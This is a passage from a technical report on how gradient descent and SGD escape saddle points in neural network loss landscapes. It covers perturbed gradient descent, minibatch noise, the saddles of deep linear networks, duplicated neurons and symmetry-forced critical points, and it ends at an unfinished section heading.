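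Shamir also proved an upper bound that is exponential in D up to logarithmic factors, so the wait is a constant for any fixed depth. The wait grows with depth because the saddles can become very flat. Where exactly two weights of the chain are zero, the saddle is strict, but its downward curvature is proportional to the product of the remaining weights and can be exponentially small. Du's saddles all have the same curvature, and the waits grow because of what happened at earlier saddles.

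### Wider layers and other starts

A product of matrices can change sign without passing through zero. Shamir tested gradient descent on products of 25 × 25 matrices, with depths from 2 to 8 and minus the identity matrix as the target. He ran 50 trials for each setting and stopped any run that reached a billion steps. The time still seemed to grow exponentially with depth under Xavier initialisation and under a near-identity start with very small random deviations, but not with larger deviations. After further experiments with other objectives, he concluded that the exponential slowdown was "not particularly common".

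For deep linear networks with a Gaussian start, the time gradient descent takes depends strongly on width. Du and Hu (2019), in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved that if the layers are wider than the network's depth D by a factor that depends on the data, gradient descent needs about as many steps as it would for a single layer. Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020), in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks*, proved a near-converse. If no layer is wider than about D^(1−a), for some fixed a between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 0.9 the loss barely moves for a number of steps exponential in Dᵃ. They also showed that width does not need to grow with depth if the weights start as random orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths.

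The sign problem partly remains at fixed width. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization under Random Initialization*, proved polynomial-time convergence for a product of four square matrices, with a target whose singular values are all equal and an extra term in the loss that keeps the layers balanced. The guarantee holds with high probability for complex weights, but covers only about half of the starts for real weights. In the other half, the determinant of the product has the opposite sign to the target's, and they showed that gradient flow from exactly balanced real starts of this kind converges to a saddle, with the loss never reaching zero. Exactly balanced starts have zero volume among all starts, so this does not contradict the result of Lee and colleagues.

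Changing the start can remove the wait even in narrow networks. *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Residual Networks* (Wu, Wang and Ma, 2019) sets the last layer to zero and every other layer to the identity. From this start, gradient descent reaches accuracy ε for any target in about D³ log(1/ε) steps, where D is the depth, as long as no layer is narrower than the input. With two weights and a target of −1, gradient descent spends a long time near the origin if it starts at (0.999, 1.001), but goes straight to a minimum from (1, 0). In the paper's experiments, the number of steps grew more slowly than the bound, roughly like the square root of the depth when the target was minus the identity and in proportion to the depth for random targets.

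## How does random noise speed up the escape?

A small random push near a strict saddle moves the weights off the thin set of points from which gradient descent escapes slowly. With such pushes, the number of steps needed to escape strict saddles grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of weights. Minibatch noise can have the same effect if some of it points along directions that lead away from the saddle, and measurements on small networks suggest that some of it does.

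### Adding a push by hand

Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping From Saddle Points*, added a random vector to every step of SGD so that the noise acted in every direction. They assumed that every point of the loss surface has a gradient of at least some fixed size, or a Hessian eigenvalue below some fixed negative number, or lies close to a local minimum around which the loss curves upward in all directions. For a small enough learning rate η, the weights then, with high probability, reach a point within about √η of a local minimum after about 1/η² steps. The weakness of this result is that the number of steps also grows with d, the number of weights. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, put that growth at order d⁴ or more. For a network with 124 million weights, d⁴ is about 2 × 10³².

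Jin and colleagues replaced d⁴ with the fourth power of a logarithm. Their method, perturbed gradient descent, uses the full gradient and adds a push only when the gradient is small. It needs these quantities:

- ℓ, the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, as before;
- ρ, a Lipschitz constant for the Hessian, so that ‖∇²L(w) − ∇²L(w′)‖ ≤ ρ‖w − w′‖, which limits how fast the curvature changes;
- B, an upper bound on how far the loss at the start lies above its lowest possible value;
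- ε, the accuracy, and δ, the probability of failure that the user accepts.

The target is an approximate second-order stationary point, which here means a point w with

‖∇L(w)‖ ≤ ε and λ_min(∇²L(w)) ≥ −√(ρε)

The square root links the two conditions. Suppose the gradient is zero and the curvature in some direction is −κ. Moving a distance s in that direction lowers the loss by about ½κs², but the curvature can change by up to ρs over that distance, reducing this drop by up to ρs³/6. At s = κ/ρ, the loss has dropped by at least κ³/(3ρ²). For κ = √(ρε), this equals ⅓√(ε³/ρ), and the algorithm checks for a drop of this order.

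Before it starts, the algorithm computes χ = 3·max{ln(dℓB/(cε²δ)), 4}, where c is a small constant, and from it five settings:

- the learning rate, η = c/ℓ;
- the radius of the push, r = √c·ε/(χ²ℓ);
- the gradient threshold, g = √c·ε/χ²;
- the loss threshold, F = (c/χ³)·√(ε³/ρ);
- the waiting time, T = χℓ/(c²√(ρε)).

It then repeats three lines:

1. If the gradient is no longer than g and more than T steps have passed since the last push, store the current weights and add a displacement drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r.
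2. If exactly T steps have passed since the last push and the loss is not at least F lower than at the stored weights, stop and return the stored weights.
3. Take an ordinary step, w ← w − η∇L(w).

Line 2 returns the weights from before the push, because the failure of the push is evidence that they had no strongly negative curvature.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a point that meets the target, after a number of steps of order

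(ℓB/ε²) · log⁴(dℓB/(ε²δ))

The rate follows from how much the loss falls per step. While the gradient is longer than g, each step lowers the loss by at least ηg²/2, which is c²ε²/(2χ⁴ℓ). After a successful push, the loss falls by F over T steps, an average of c³ε²/(χ⁴ℓ) per step. The run can lower the loss by at most B in total, so it ends within about χ⁴ℓB/(c³ε²) steps. The factor χ⁴ is the fourth power of the logarithm in the rate.

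Gradient descent has a standard bound of ℓB/ε² steps just to reach a gradient of length ε, so the guarantee about curvature adds only the logarithmic factor. That factor is still large, since χ is at least 12 and χ⁴ is therefore at least 20,736. This makes the formula better for comparing how the time scales than for predicting the length of a run. *Escape saddle points by a simple gradient-descent based algorithm* (2021) describes a later method that also uses only gradients and improves the dependence on log d by a polynomial factor.

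The algorithm can still stop at a degenerate saddle such as the origin of the three-weight network, which meets the theorem's target exactly. The theorem also applies only if ℓ and ρ are finite, and for most networks they are not finite over the whole space of weights. Jin and colleagues avoided this problem for the loss ½‖UUᵀ − M‖², where M is a given symmetric matrix and U has fewer columns than rows. They showed that U stays within a fixed bound throughout the run, and used the values of ℓ and ρ inside that region. Every saddle of this loss is strict and every local minimum is global, so perturbed gradient descent reaches a global minimum even from the critical point U = 0.

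### Why one push is enough

In the two-dimensional example, x₁² − x₂² with η = ¼, gradient descent escapes 18 steps after a push sets x₂ to 10⁻³, however small x₂ was before.

A random push may point mostly along x₁, which does not help the run escape. If x₂ starts at zero and the push is drawn uniformly from a disc of radius 10⁻³, |x₂| ends up below 10⁻⁵ only 1.3% of the time. Otherwise, the run escapes within 29 steps. In d dimensions, a push of size r typically has a component of about r/√d along any one direction. For 124 million weights, that is about 11,000 times smaller than r. Since x₂ grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, it needs only 23 more steps to make up the difference, which is why the number of weights enters the rate through a logarithm.

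This calculation assumes a quadratic loss. When the curvature varies, the starting points in the ball from which descent stays stuck form a bent slab whose exact shape is unknown. Jin and colleagues bounded the thickness of this slab by following two runs at once, because enclosing it in a flat slab would give a bound that again contains powers of d.

Let e be the direction of the most negative eigenvalue, −κ, and let p be the chance of failure allowed for a single push. Take two starts, u and w, that differ only along e and by at least pr/(2√d). Suppose the run from u is stuck, so its loss does not fall by the required amount. Jin and colleagues show that this run must then stay within a small ball around the saddle, where the Hessian is almost constant. As long as the run from w also stays in such a ball, the difference v between the two runs follows

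v ← (I − ηH − ηΔ)v

where H is the Hessian at the saddle and Δ is a small error from the changing curvature. Each step multiplies the component of v along e by at least 1 + ηκ/2. After a number of steps proportional to log(d/p)/(ηκ), apart from constants and the ratio ℓ/κ inside the logarithm, the two runs would be too far apart to fit in the ball together. So the run from w has left, and its loss has fallen.

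The two-dimensional example behaves the same way. If the x₂ values of two runs differ by 10⁻⁶, the difference exceeds 2 at step 36, so by then at least one of the values has left the interval from −1 to 1.

The stuck points therefore occupy a length of at most pr/√d on each line through the ball parallel to e. The average length of such a line inside the ball is at least r/√d, so the stuck points make up at most a fraction p of the ball. This bound holds wherever the slab is. The algorithm also adds new noise at each saddle, so waiting at one saddle does not lengthen the wait at the next, as it does for plain gradient descent on the function of Du and colleagues.

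### What minibatch noise does at each step

Few people training networks add noise by hand. They use SGD and rely on the minibatch noise that comes with it.

The effect of this noise near a saddle has a simple formula, which Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, derived as part of a wider analysis of SGD. Let z be the displacement from the saddle along a direction with eigenvalue λ < 0, and let σ² be the variance of the gradient noise in that direction. If the loss is quadratic and the noise averages to zero, then one step changes the expected value of z² as follows:

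expected new z² = (1 + η|λ|)² z² + η²σ²

The saddle amplifies whatever displacement is already there, and the noise adds a fixed amount. Adding up the contributions of all the steps shows that, when η|λ| is small, the noise is worth a starting displacement of σ√(η/(2|λ|)). The escape time is then roughly

T ≈ (1/(η|λ|)) · ln(R/s)

where R is the distance that counts as escape and s is the larger of the actual starting displacement and σ√(η/(2|λ|)). Balsubramani tested this on a three-dimensional saddle with one downward direction and found that the measured escape times followed the formula.

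If gradient descent starts exactly at the saddle in the two-dimensional example, with σ = 10⁻³, the typical (root-mean-square) size of x₂ passes 1 at step 21. If the noise is Gaussian, about 14% of runs are still in the square after 25 steps and 2% after 30. Making the noise a thousand times weaker delays the escape by 17 steps. A minibatch 100 times larger makes the noise 10 times weaker, which delays the escape by about six steps.

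The escape time depends only logarithmically on the strength of the noise, so weak noise works nearly as well as strong noise. But noise does not change the factor 1/(η|λ|), so a saddle with slight downward curvature is slow to leave however noisy the gradients are. Where the curvature is exactly zero, displacements are not amplified and the weights drift like a random walk. With η = ¼ and σ = 10⁻³, drifting a distance of 0.1 takes about 160,000 steps.

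### Guarantees for SGD

Pemantle proved in 1990 that noisy methods of this kind, with learning rates that shrink towards zero, have probability zero of converging to a saddle whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue and no zero eigenvalue. His result does not cover the curves and surfaces of saddles that networks have, because the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue along them. Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues (2020), in *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems*, extended it to smooth connected sets of strict saddles whose non-zero eigenvalues are bounded away from zero. Their theorem covers bounded noise and learning rates proportional to 1/nᵖ at step n, with 0 < p ≤ 1. Unlike the theorem of Lee and colleagues for plain gradient descent, it holds for every starting point, including the saddle itself, because the randomness comes from the noise instead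 of the starting point.

A guarantee that SGD does not converge to a saddle point is only interesting if the learning rate shrinks. With a constant learning rate and noise that persists everywhere, SGD never stops moving, so it does not converge to any point, whether a saddle or a minimum.

The theorem requires that, at every point, the noise pushes in every direction by at least some fixed positive amount on average. Mertikopoulos and colleagues note that a typical loss averaged over at least d examples satisfies this, where d is the number of weights. But an overparameterised network usually has fewer examples than weights. Minibatch noise is a combination of the gradients of individual examples, so with N examples it spans at most N dimensions, and if N is smaller than d, there are always directions with no noise.

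The fastest rate for plain SGD rests on a similar assumption. Fang, Lin and Zhang (2019), in *Sharp Analysis for Nonconvex SGD Escaping from Saddle Points*, assume that the noise has at most a ¼ chance of landing in any given slab thinner than σ/(4√d), whichever way the slab faces. Here σ bounds the length of the whole noise vector. A single SGD step then leaves the stuck region of Jin and colleagues with probability at least ¾. SGD therefore meets the target above after about ε⁻³·⁵ stochastic gradients, where ε is again the accuracy. Several researchers had conjectured that it needs ε⁻⁴.

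Fang and colleagues analyse ordinary SGD with a special stopping rule. The rule checks whether the weights move a distance of order √ε within about ε⁻² steps. If they do, the loss has typically fallen by about ε¹·⁵, and the step count restarts. This can happen at most about ε⁻¹·⁵ times, so the total is about ε⁻³·⁵ steps. If the weights do not move that far, the method returns their average over those steps. When the minibatch noise does not satisfy the assumption, adding Gaussian noise on an occasional step restores the guarantee.

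Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2018), in *Escaping Saddles with Stochastic Gradients*, asked for much less. They assume only that the stochastic gradient has a component along v, the eigenvector of the smallest Hessian eigenvalue:

E[(v · ∇L_x(w))²] > γ for every w

Here L_x is the loss on a single random example x, E is the average over examples, and γ is a fixed positive number. The noise can be zero in every other direction. Under this condition, a single SGD step can replace the artificial push in perturbed gradient descent. The number of steps is of order 1/ε², up to logarithms, and no longer depends explicitly on d. Their curvature target is slightly looser, at −√ρ·ε^(2/5). They also proved a slower rate for SGD alone, with an occasional step at a larger learning rate.

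The table uses the comparison by Fang and colleagues, which includes a result that Jin and co-authors proved in 2019 for SGD with added noise. The rates omit constants and logarithms, and all are for the same target.

| Result | Noise | Stochastic gradients | With ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Added at every step | a power of d, times ε⁻⁸ | a power of d, times 10¹⁶ |
| Daneshmand and colleagues | Minibatch noise along v | d⁴ε⁻⁵ at worst | d⁴ × 10¹⁰ |
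| Jin and co-authors, 2019 | Added | ε⁻⁴ | 10⁸ |
| Fang and colleagues | Minibatch noise in every direction | ε⁻³·⁵ | 10⁷ |

The bound grows as 1/γ⁴. When the noise is spread evenly, its variance along v is proportional to 1/d, which produces the factor d⁴ in the second row. The factor is much smaller if the noise is concentrated along v. Methods that reduce the gradient noise by reusing earlier gradients need only about ε⁻³.

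### How much noise reaches the escape directions

Daneshmand and colleagues proved that the noise does reach v in one simple model, a single unit whose loss on an input x is φ(w · x) for some function φ. They assume that inputs have length at most 1 and that |φ″| ≤ c|φ′| for some constant c, which holds for the sigmoid function with c = 1. The Hessian is the average of φ″(w · x)xxᵀ, so for an eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ < 0,

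|λ| = |E[φ″(w · x)(v · x)²]| ≤ c·E[|φ′(w · x)|·|v · x|] ≤ c·√(E[(φ′(w · x)(v · x))²])

The last square root contains the mean squared component of the stochastic gradient along v, which is therefore at least λ²/c². A direction perpendicular to every input has no noise along it, but the loss does not change along it either, so it cannot be an escape direction.

The bound weakens as the saddle gets flatter, but this adds little to the escape time. With c = 1, λ = −0.01, η = 0.1 and minibatches of one example, the noise has a standard deviation of at least 0.01 along v, which has the same effect as a starting displacement of about 0.022. The formula for T then gives about 3,800 steps to travel a distance of 1, compared with 13,800 for plain gradient descent starting 10⁻⁶ away.

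Daneshmand and colleagues tested the assumption on real networks using MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. For each network, they drew 30 random settings of the weights and measured the mean squared component of the single-example gradients along each eigenvector of the Hessian. They did the same for random vectors drawn uniformly from a ball, after scaling all vectors to the same length. As they added units or layers, the mean squared component of the random vectors along v shrank in proportion to 1/d, while that of the gradients stayed roughly the same. The gradients also had larger components along directions with more strongly negative curvature.

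This is evidence that minibatch noise favours escape directions, but the test was done at random settings of the weights, not at saddles. The full gradient is not zero at those settings, so it contributes to the measured component. Because of the scaling, the results also don't show how large the noise is. The assumption fails at the origin of the two-weight network, where the gradient of every example is zero. A later section covers saddles of this kind.

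Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, compared the covariance of minibatch noise with the Hessian in trained networks rather than early in training. The two matrices had nearly the same eigenvectors. Within single fully connected layers, the noise variance along each of the 1,000 most curved directions was proportional to a power of the curvature. The exponent was close to 1 for squared error and about 1.4 for cross-entropy. With an exponent of 1.4, a direction with a hundredth of another's curvature has about 1/630 of its noise variance.

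These directions all curve upward, so the measurements do not show directly how much noise reaches a downward direction, but Zhang, Yang and Tu's explanation suggests an answer. If h_x is the Hessian of the loss on one example, the curvature λ along v is the average of v · h_x v, while the noise variance along v is proportional to the average of ‖h_x v‖². If this also held near a saddle, the variance along an escape direction would be at least proportional to λ², as in the single-unit model. It could be much larger, because upward and downward curvatures from different examples cancel in λ but not in the average of squares. Their derivation assumes a point late in training, near a minimum, so applying it to saddles is an extrapolation.

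Suppose the power law did carry over, with |λ| in place of the curvature and an exponent between 1 and 2. The noise in an escape direction with a thousandth of the largest curvature would then have a standard deviation about 30 to 1,000 times smaller than in the steepest direction. By the formula for T, escape would take between 3.5/(η|λ|) and 6.9/(η|λ|) more steps than if the noise were equally strong in both directions, so the weaker noise would delay the escape but not prevent it.

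## Which saddle points do neural network losses have?

Neural network losses have both strict and degenerate saddles, so the theorems about random starts and noise cover only some of them. The University of Washington lecture slides *Non-convex Optimization Landscape* list problems in which every saddle is strict and every local minimum is global, including factorising a matrix, filling in its missing entries, and training a two-layer network whose units square their input. In linear networks with three or more weight matrices, some saddles are degenerate. Networks with activation functions also have lines of saddles, mostly strict, where two neurons compute the same thing.

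### A chain of weights

The toy network from the start of this report, extended to D weights, has the loss

L = ½(1 − w₁w₂⋯w_D)²

Write p for the product of all the weights, pᵢ for the product of all except wᵢ, and pᵢⱼ for the product of all except wᵢ and wⱼ. The derivatives are then

∂L/∂wᵢ = −(1 − p)pᵢ

∂²L/∂wᵢ² = pᵢ²

∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = pᵢpⱼ − (1 − p)pᵢⱼ

The gradient is zero either when p = 1, which gives a global minimum, or when every pᵢ is zero, which requires at least two zero weights. In the second case p is also zero, and the only entries of the Hessian that can differ from zero are the −pᵢⱼ. There are two possibilities, which Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, also work out:

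- If exactly two weights are zero, pᵢⱼ is non-zero for that pair only. It equals q, the product of the remaining weights, and the Hessian has eigenvalues q and −q, with all others zero. The saddle is strict. With D = 2 no weights remain, q is 1, and the eigenvalues at the origin are 1 and −1.
- If three or more weights are zero, every pᵢⱼ is zero and so is the whole Hessian. The saddle is degenerate.

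With three weights, the saddles are the points on the three coordinate axes. The downward curvature is −0.5 at (0, 0, 0.5), −0.01 at (0, 0, 0.01), and zero at the origin. A run can therefore be near a strict saddle that is almost as flat as a degenerate one. With D weights, the strict saddles form surfaces with D − 2 dimensions and the degenerate ones form surfaces with D − 3, so degenerate saddles are much rarer.

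The order of a saddle measures how flat the loss is in the downward direction. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* defines a saddle as having order n if a downward direction first appears in the (n + 1)th derivative, so a strict saddle has order 1. Near the origin of the chain, the loss is about ½ − w₁w₂⋯w_D, so the origin has order D − 1, which is the number of hidden layers. The same holds when the weights are matrices. The next section covers how the time needed to leave the origin grows with this order.

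Residual connections and weight decay, two common design choices, both change this saddle. In a residual network, each layer adds its result to its input, so a layer of the chain multiplies by 1 + wᵢ instead of wᵢ. The flat saddle is then at the point where every wᵢ is −1, far from the small weights with which training usually starts. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, adds ½β(w₁² + ⋯ + w_D²) to the loss and therefore β to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. In the two-weight network, the origin remains a strict saddle if β is below 1. With three or more weights, the eigenvalues at the origin are all zero without weight decay, so they become β and the origin becomes a local minimum. If β = 0.01 and three weights start at the same positive value below about 0.01, gradient flow shrinks them to zero.

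Without weight decay, gradient flow from a random start never ends at any saddle of the chain, including the degenerate ones that the theorem of Lee and colleagues does not cover. Every wᵢ² changes at the same rate, 2(1 − p)p, so the difference between any two of them stays constant. To end at a saddle, at least two weights must reach zero, which can happen only if they started at exactly the same size.

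### Linear networks with matrices

Replacing each weight by a matrix gives a deep linear network, whose output is W_D⋯W₁x for an input x. Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that every local minimum is global in networks with one hidden layer. Kawaguchi extended this result to any depth in 2016 and proved that every other critical point is a saddle. With one hidden layer all of these saddles are strict, but deeper networks also have degenerate ones, such as the point where every matrix is zero. Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, classified every critical point. They assume squared error, at least as many inputs as outputs, at least as many training examples as inputs, and data without exact coincidences.

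The best linear fit to the data splits into modes, each linking one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs with strength τ. The largest strength is τ₁. At every critical point, the network fits some modes exactly and leaves out the rest. The loss is then half the sum of τ² over the omitted modes, up to a constant.

Suppose there are three modes, with strengths 3, 2 and 1, and that every layer has at least three units. There are eight sets of modes that a critical point can fit:

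| Modes fitted | Loss | Type of critical point |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | strict or degenerate saddle |
| 1 | 6.5 | strict saddle |
| 2 | 5 | strict saddle |
| 2 and 1 | 4.5 | strict saddle |
| 3 | 2.5 | strict or degenerate saddle |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | strict saddle |
| 3 and 2 | 0.5 | strict or degenerate saddle |
| 3, 2 and 1 | 0 | global minimum |

A degenerate saddle can occur only where the network fits the strongest modes and none of the weaker ones, so its loss must be 7, 2.5 or 0.5. If the narrowest layer had two units, the network could fit at most two modes, and the points with loss 0.5 would be the global minima.

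When the network fits a weaker mode and ignores a stronger one, it can lower the loss by redirecting some of its capacity. Wendin and Altafini show how to construct the downward direction. Take a network with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs, and modes of strength 3 and 2. At one saddle, the hidden unit carries only the mode of strength 2: its incoming weights are (0, 2) and its outgoing weights are (0, 1). Now let it carry a little of the other mode as well, with incoming weights (3s, 2) and outgoing weights (s, 1). The network then fits part of the stronger mode, an amount 3s², but it also mixes the two modes up, with errors of 2s and 3s. The loss is

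½[(3 − 3s²)² + (2s)² + (3s)²] = 4.5 − 2.5s² + 4.5s⁴

Fitting part of the stronger mode lowers the loss more than the mixing raises it, so the loss falls in proportion to s². In general it falls by about ½(τᵢ² − τⱼ²)s², where τᵢ is the strength of the ignored mode and τⱼ that of the fitted mode. The saddle is therefore flatter when the two strengths are closer.

When the network already fits the r strongest modes, it can improve only by adding a new mode, and the type of saddle depends on whether there is room for one. Achour and colleagues test this by removing each pair of layers in turn, which leaves two pieces: the layers between the pair, and the layers outside it, joined through the data. Each piece has rank at least r, meaning it can carry at least r independent signals. If both pieces have rank above r for some pair, changing those two layers together can add a new mode and lower the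 loss in proportion to the square of the size of the change, so the saddle is strict. If every pair leaves at least one piece with rank exactly r, no change to the weights lowers the loss at second order, and the saddle is degenerate.

A saddle is always degenerate when at least three of the weight matrices have rank exactly r, where r is the number of modes the network fits. For example, if a network with three weight matrices fits only the strongest mode and all three matrices have rank 1, the saddle is degenerate. If the last matrix instead has rank 2, a small change to the first two matrices can use its extra rank to begin fitting a second mode, so the saddle is strict. The same rule applies to the chain with r = 0, because a weight of zero has rank 0. A network with one hidden layer has only two weight matrices, so changing both can always begin to fit another mode, and every saddle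 is strict.

A strict saddle can still behave like a degenerate one for some initialisations. If all the weight matrices start out diagonal, gradient flow keeps them diagonal, and the network acts as a set of separate chains, one for each mode. Suppose the network fits the mode of strength 2, while the chain for the mode of strength 3 has three zero weights. The full Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, but moving in the corresponding downward direction requires a unit to mix the two modes, which diagonal matrices cannot do. Within the diagonal set, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. Wendin and Altafini point out that this set has zero volume, so a generic run avoids it. Many theoretical studies use diagonal or equivalent initialisations because they simplify the equations, so these studies can make a saddle look flatter than it would be for an ordinary run.

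Achour and colleagues also compared strict and degenerate saddles in an experiment. They used Adam to train linear networks of depth 5 on random data. Each run started near a saddle, at a distance of about 10% of the size of the saddle's weights. The loss fell quickly in runs that began near strict saddles. In runs that began near degenerate ones, it typically stayed flat for many epochs, and anyone who stopped training during that time could not have told the saddle from a global minimum.

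A theorem on deep linear networks shows that gradient flow from almost every start converges to the best fit that uses some limited number of modes. This rules out the four sets of modes in the table that leave out a stronger mode while fitting a weaker one, but a run could still end at a degenerate saddle. Achour and colleagues re-examined Du and Hu's proof for very wide networks with a Gaussian start and found that gradient descent meets no degenerate saddle on its way.

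### Splitting a neuron in two

Networks with activation functions have a further source of saddles, which Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, discovered. It appears when a network has more neurons than it uses. Consider one hidden layer with the output

f(x) = a₁φ(u₁·x) + a₂φ(u₂·x) + ⋯

where φ is the activation function, uⱼ holds the incoming weights of neuron j, and aⱼ is its outgoing weight. (A constant input can supply the bias.) For squared error, let e(x) be the output minus the target. The slopes of the loss are then

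- Σ e(x)φ(uⱼ·x) for the outgoing weight aⱼ,
- aⱼ Σ e(x)φ′(uⱼ·x)x for the incoming weights uⱼ,

with each sum running over the training examples.

At a critical point of a narrow network, a neuron with incoming weights u and nonzero outgoing weight a can be replaced by two neurons that both have incoming weights u and have outgoing weights γa and (1 − γ)a, for any number γ. Together they contribute what the original neuron did, so the output and every e(x) stay the same. The slope for each new outgoing weight is the same sum as before, which was zero. The slope for each new set of incoming weights is the old slope multiplied by γ or 1 − γ, so it is also zero. The wider network therefore has a critical point for every γ, and these points form a straight line. With more than two copies, they form a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set, usually called a plateau.

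To find out whether the loss falls on either side of the line, move the two copies apart. Change the incoming weights of the first to u + (1 − γ)δ and those of the second to u − γδ, where δ is a small vector. The first-order effects on the output cancel, and what remains changes the loss by about

½γ(1 − γ) δ·Mδ, with M = a Σ e(x)φ″(u·x)xxᵀ

Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, call M the inner Hessian. The factor γ(1 − γ) is positive between 0 and 1 and negative outside, so the type of critical point depends on M and γ together. If the narrow network was at a local minimum with a non-zero loss, the cases are:

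| Eigenvalues of M | γ between 0 and 1 | γ below 0 or above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| all positive | local minima | saddles |
| all negative | saddles | local minima |
| both signs | saddles | saddles |

At γ = 0 and γ = 1, one copy has no influence on the output and the quadratic term is zero. These points are saddles in all three cases. If the narrow network's Hessian has only positive eigenvalues, these saddles are degenerate, of order 2, because the loss falls only when the incoming and outgoing weights of the copy without influence change together.

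Ding and colleagues extend the table to any number of copies, whose shares of the original outgoing weight add up to 1. If all eigenvalues of M are positive, the point is a local minimum exactly when every share is positive. If they are all negative, it is a local minimum exactly when one share is positive and all the others are negative. Any other combination, such as shares of 1, 1 and −1, gives a saddle whenever M is not zero. With two copies, these guaranteed saddles occur only at γ = 0 and γ = 1, but with three or more copies they fill a region of positive volume within the plateau. Every point on the plateau is a local minimum if the neuron is locally constant, meaning that small changes to its incoming weights do not affect its output on any training example.

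Splitting a neuron at a saddle of the narrow network always produces saddles of the wider network. Any small change that lowers the narrow network's loss also lowers the wider network's loss when applied to every copy of the neuron.

A plateau can contain minima only if all the eigenvalues of M have the same sign, which may be less likely when the neuron has more inputs. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained networks with two inputs and one to five hidden neurons on a smooth target, starting from many random points. Without biases, 10% to 30% of the runs ended with duplicated neurons on a segment of local minima. Adding biases removed almost all such segments. Theoretical arguments by others suggest that these minima are also rare in networks with several outputs or several layers.

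Where a segment of minima does exist, it can delay training for a long time. The segment attracts nearby runs, and noise then moves the weights randomly along it because the loss is the same everywhere on it. Fukumizu and Amari argue that training escapes only when this random walk reaches an end of the segment, where the saddles begin.

Martinelli and colleagues also found long channels parallel to many of these lines. Along a channel, the loss keeps falling very slowly while the incoming weights of two neurons become equal and their outgoing weights diverge, one to plus infinity and the other to minus infinity. When they trained networks with biases from standard random initialisations, a substantial share of runs entered a channel in every data set they tried. A channel contains no finite critical point, so theorems about escaping saddles don't apply to it, though a run in one can look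 as if it has settled at a flat minimum.

These calculations need a smooth activation function. For ReLU, φ″ is zero away from the kink, so M gives no information. *A General Topological Symmetry Index for Critical Orbits* (2026) cites a separate proof that adding neurons to a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units creates negative Hessian eigenvalues and turns local minima into saddles. A later section covers how far this removes bad local minima from wide networks.

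### Why symmetry forces critical points

The split works because exchanging two neurons, with all their weights, does not change what the network computes. Two identical neurons therefore receive identical gradients, and no part of the gradient would make them different. So, as *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025) notes, a critical point of the loss restricted to weights that keep the two neurons identical is also a critical point of the full loss.

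Whether the symmetric point is a saddle depends on the Hessian, which splits into one block for changes that keep the neurons identical and one for changes that separate them. A minimum among the symmetric weights is a strict saddle of the full loss if the second block has a negative eigenvalue. For two copies with γ = ½, this depends on the sign of M. *Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory* (2025) found that points where hidden units match their duplicates are saddles in another type of network, one that stores and retrieves patterns. This may explain why duplicate units separate quickly in training.

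Other symmetries force critical points where a neuron's incoming weights u and outgoing weights a are all zero. With tanh, reversing the signs of u and a leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged. With ReLU, the rescaling of u and a described earlier does the same. Both operations leave the weights fixed only at u = 0 and a = 0, so the slope of the loss with respect to that neuron's weights must be zero there.

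If the neuron has tanh activation and small weights, it changes the loss by about a(u·g), where g = Σ e(x)x. This change flips sign with a, so the loss falls in one of the two directions. The neuron's Hessian has eigenvalues |g| and −|g|, so the saddle is strict unless g is zero. Fukumizu and Amari proved a related result for neurons with a bias: if the outgoing weight and all incoming weights except the bias are zero, the critical point is always a saddle. With ReLU, the change is a Σ e(x)φ(u·x). It also scales as a product of two small weights and flips sign with a, but it has a kink at u = 0, so the Hessian does not exist at zero weights.

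Symmetry also multiplies the number of saddles. A tanh network with ten hidden neurons has 10! orderings of the neurons and 2¹⁰ choices of sign, so a critical point with ten distinct, non-zero neurons has about 3.7 billion equivalent copies. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) also describes an embedding principle, by which the loss of a wide network contains the critical points of all narrower ones.

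### Which saddles the theorems cover

The table applies the earlier results, under their stated conditions, to each kind of saddle. "Random start" refers to the theorem of Lee and colleagues and its extensions, and "added noise" refers to results such as that of Jin and colleagues for perturbed gradient descent.

Results that rely only on minibatch noise cover fewer saddle points. The symmetries hold for the loss on each training example, so this noise cannot separate two identical neurons or move a neuron's weights away from zero once they are all zero. A later section covers how SGD behaves at these saddle points.

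| Saddle | Type | Random start | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any saddle of a linear network with one hidden layer | strict | covered | covered |
| Deep linear network that ignores a stronger mode and fits a weaker one | strict | covered | covered |
| Deep linear network that fits only the strongest modes, with room for another | strict | covered | covered |
| Deep linear network that fits only the strongest modes, with no room for another | degenerate | not covered | not covered |
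| Two copies of a neuron, where γ(1 − γ)M has a negative eigenvalue | strict | covered, although the saddles form lines | covered |
| Two copies of a neuron, one with outgoing weight zero | usually degenerate | not covered | not covered |
| Vanished tanh neuron, with g not zero | strict | covered | covered |
| Vanished ReLU neuron | no Hessian | not covered | not covered |

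## How do small initial weights delay the first escape?

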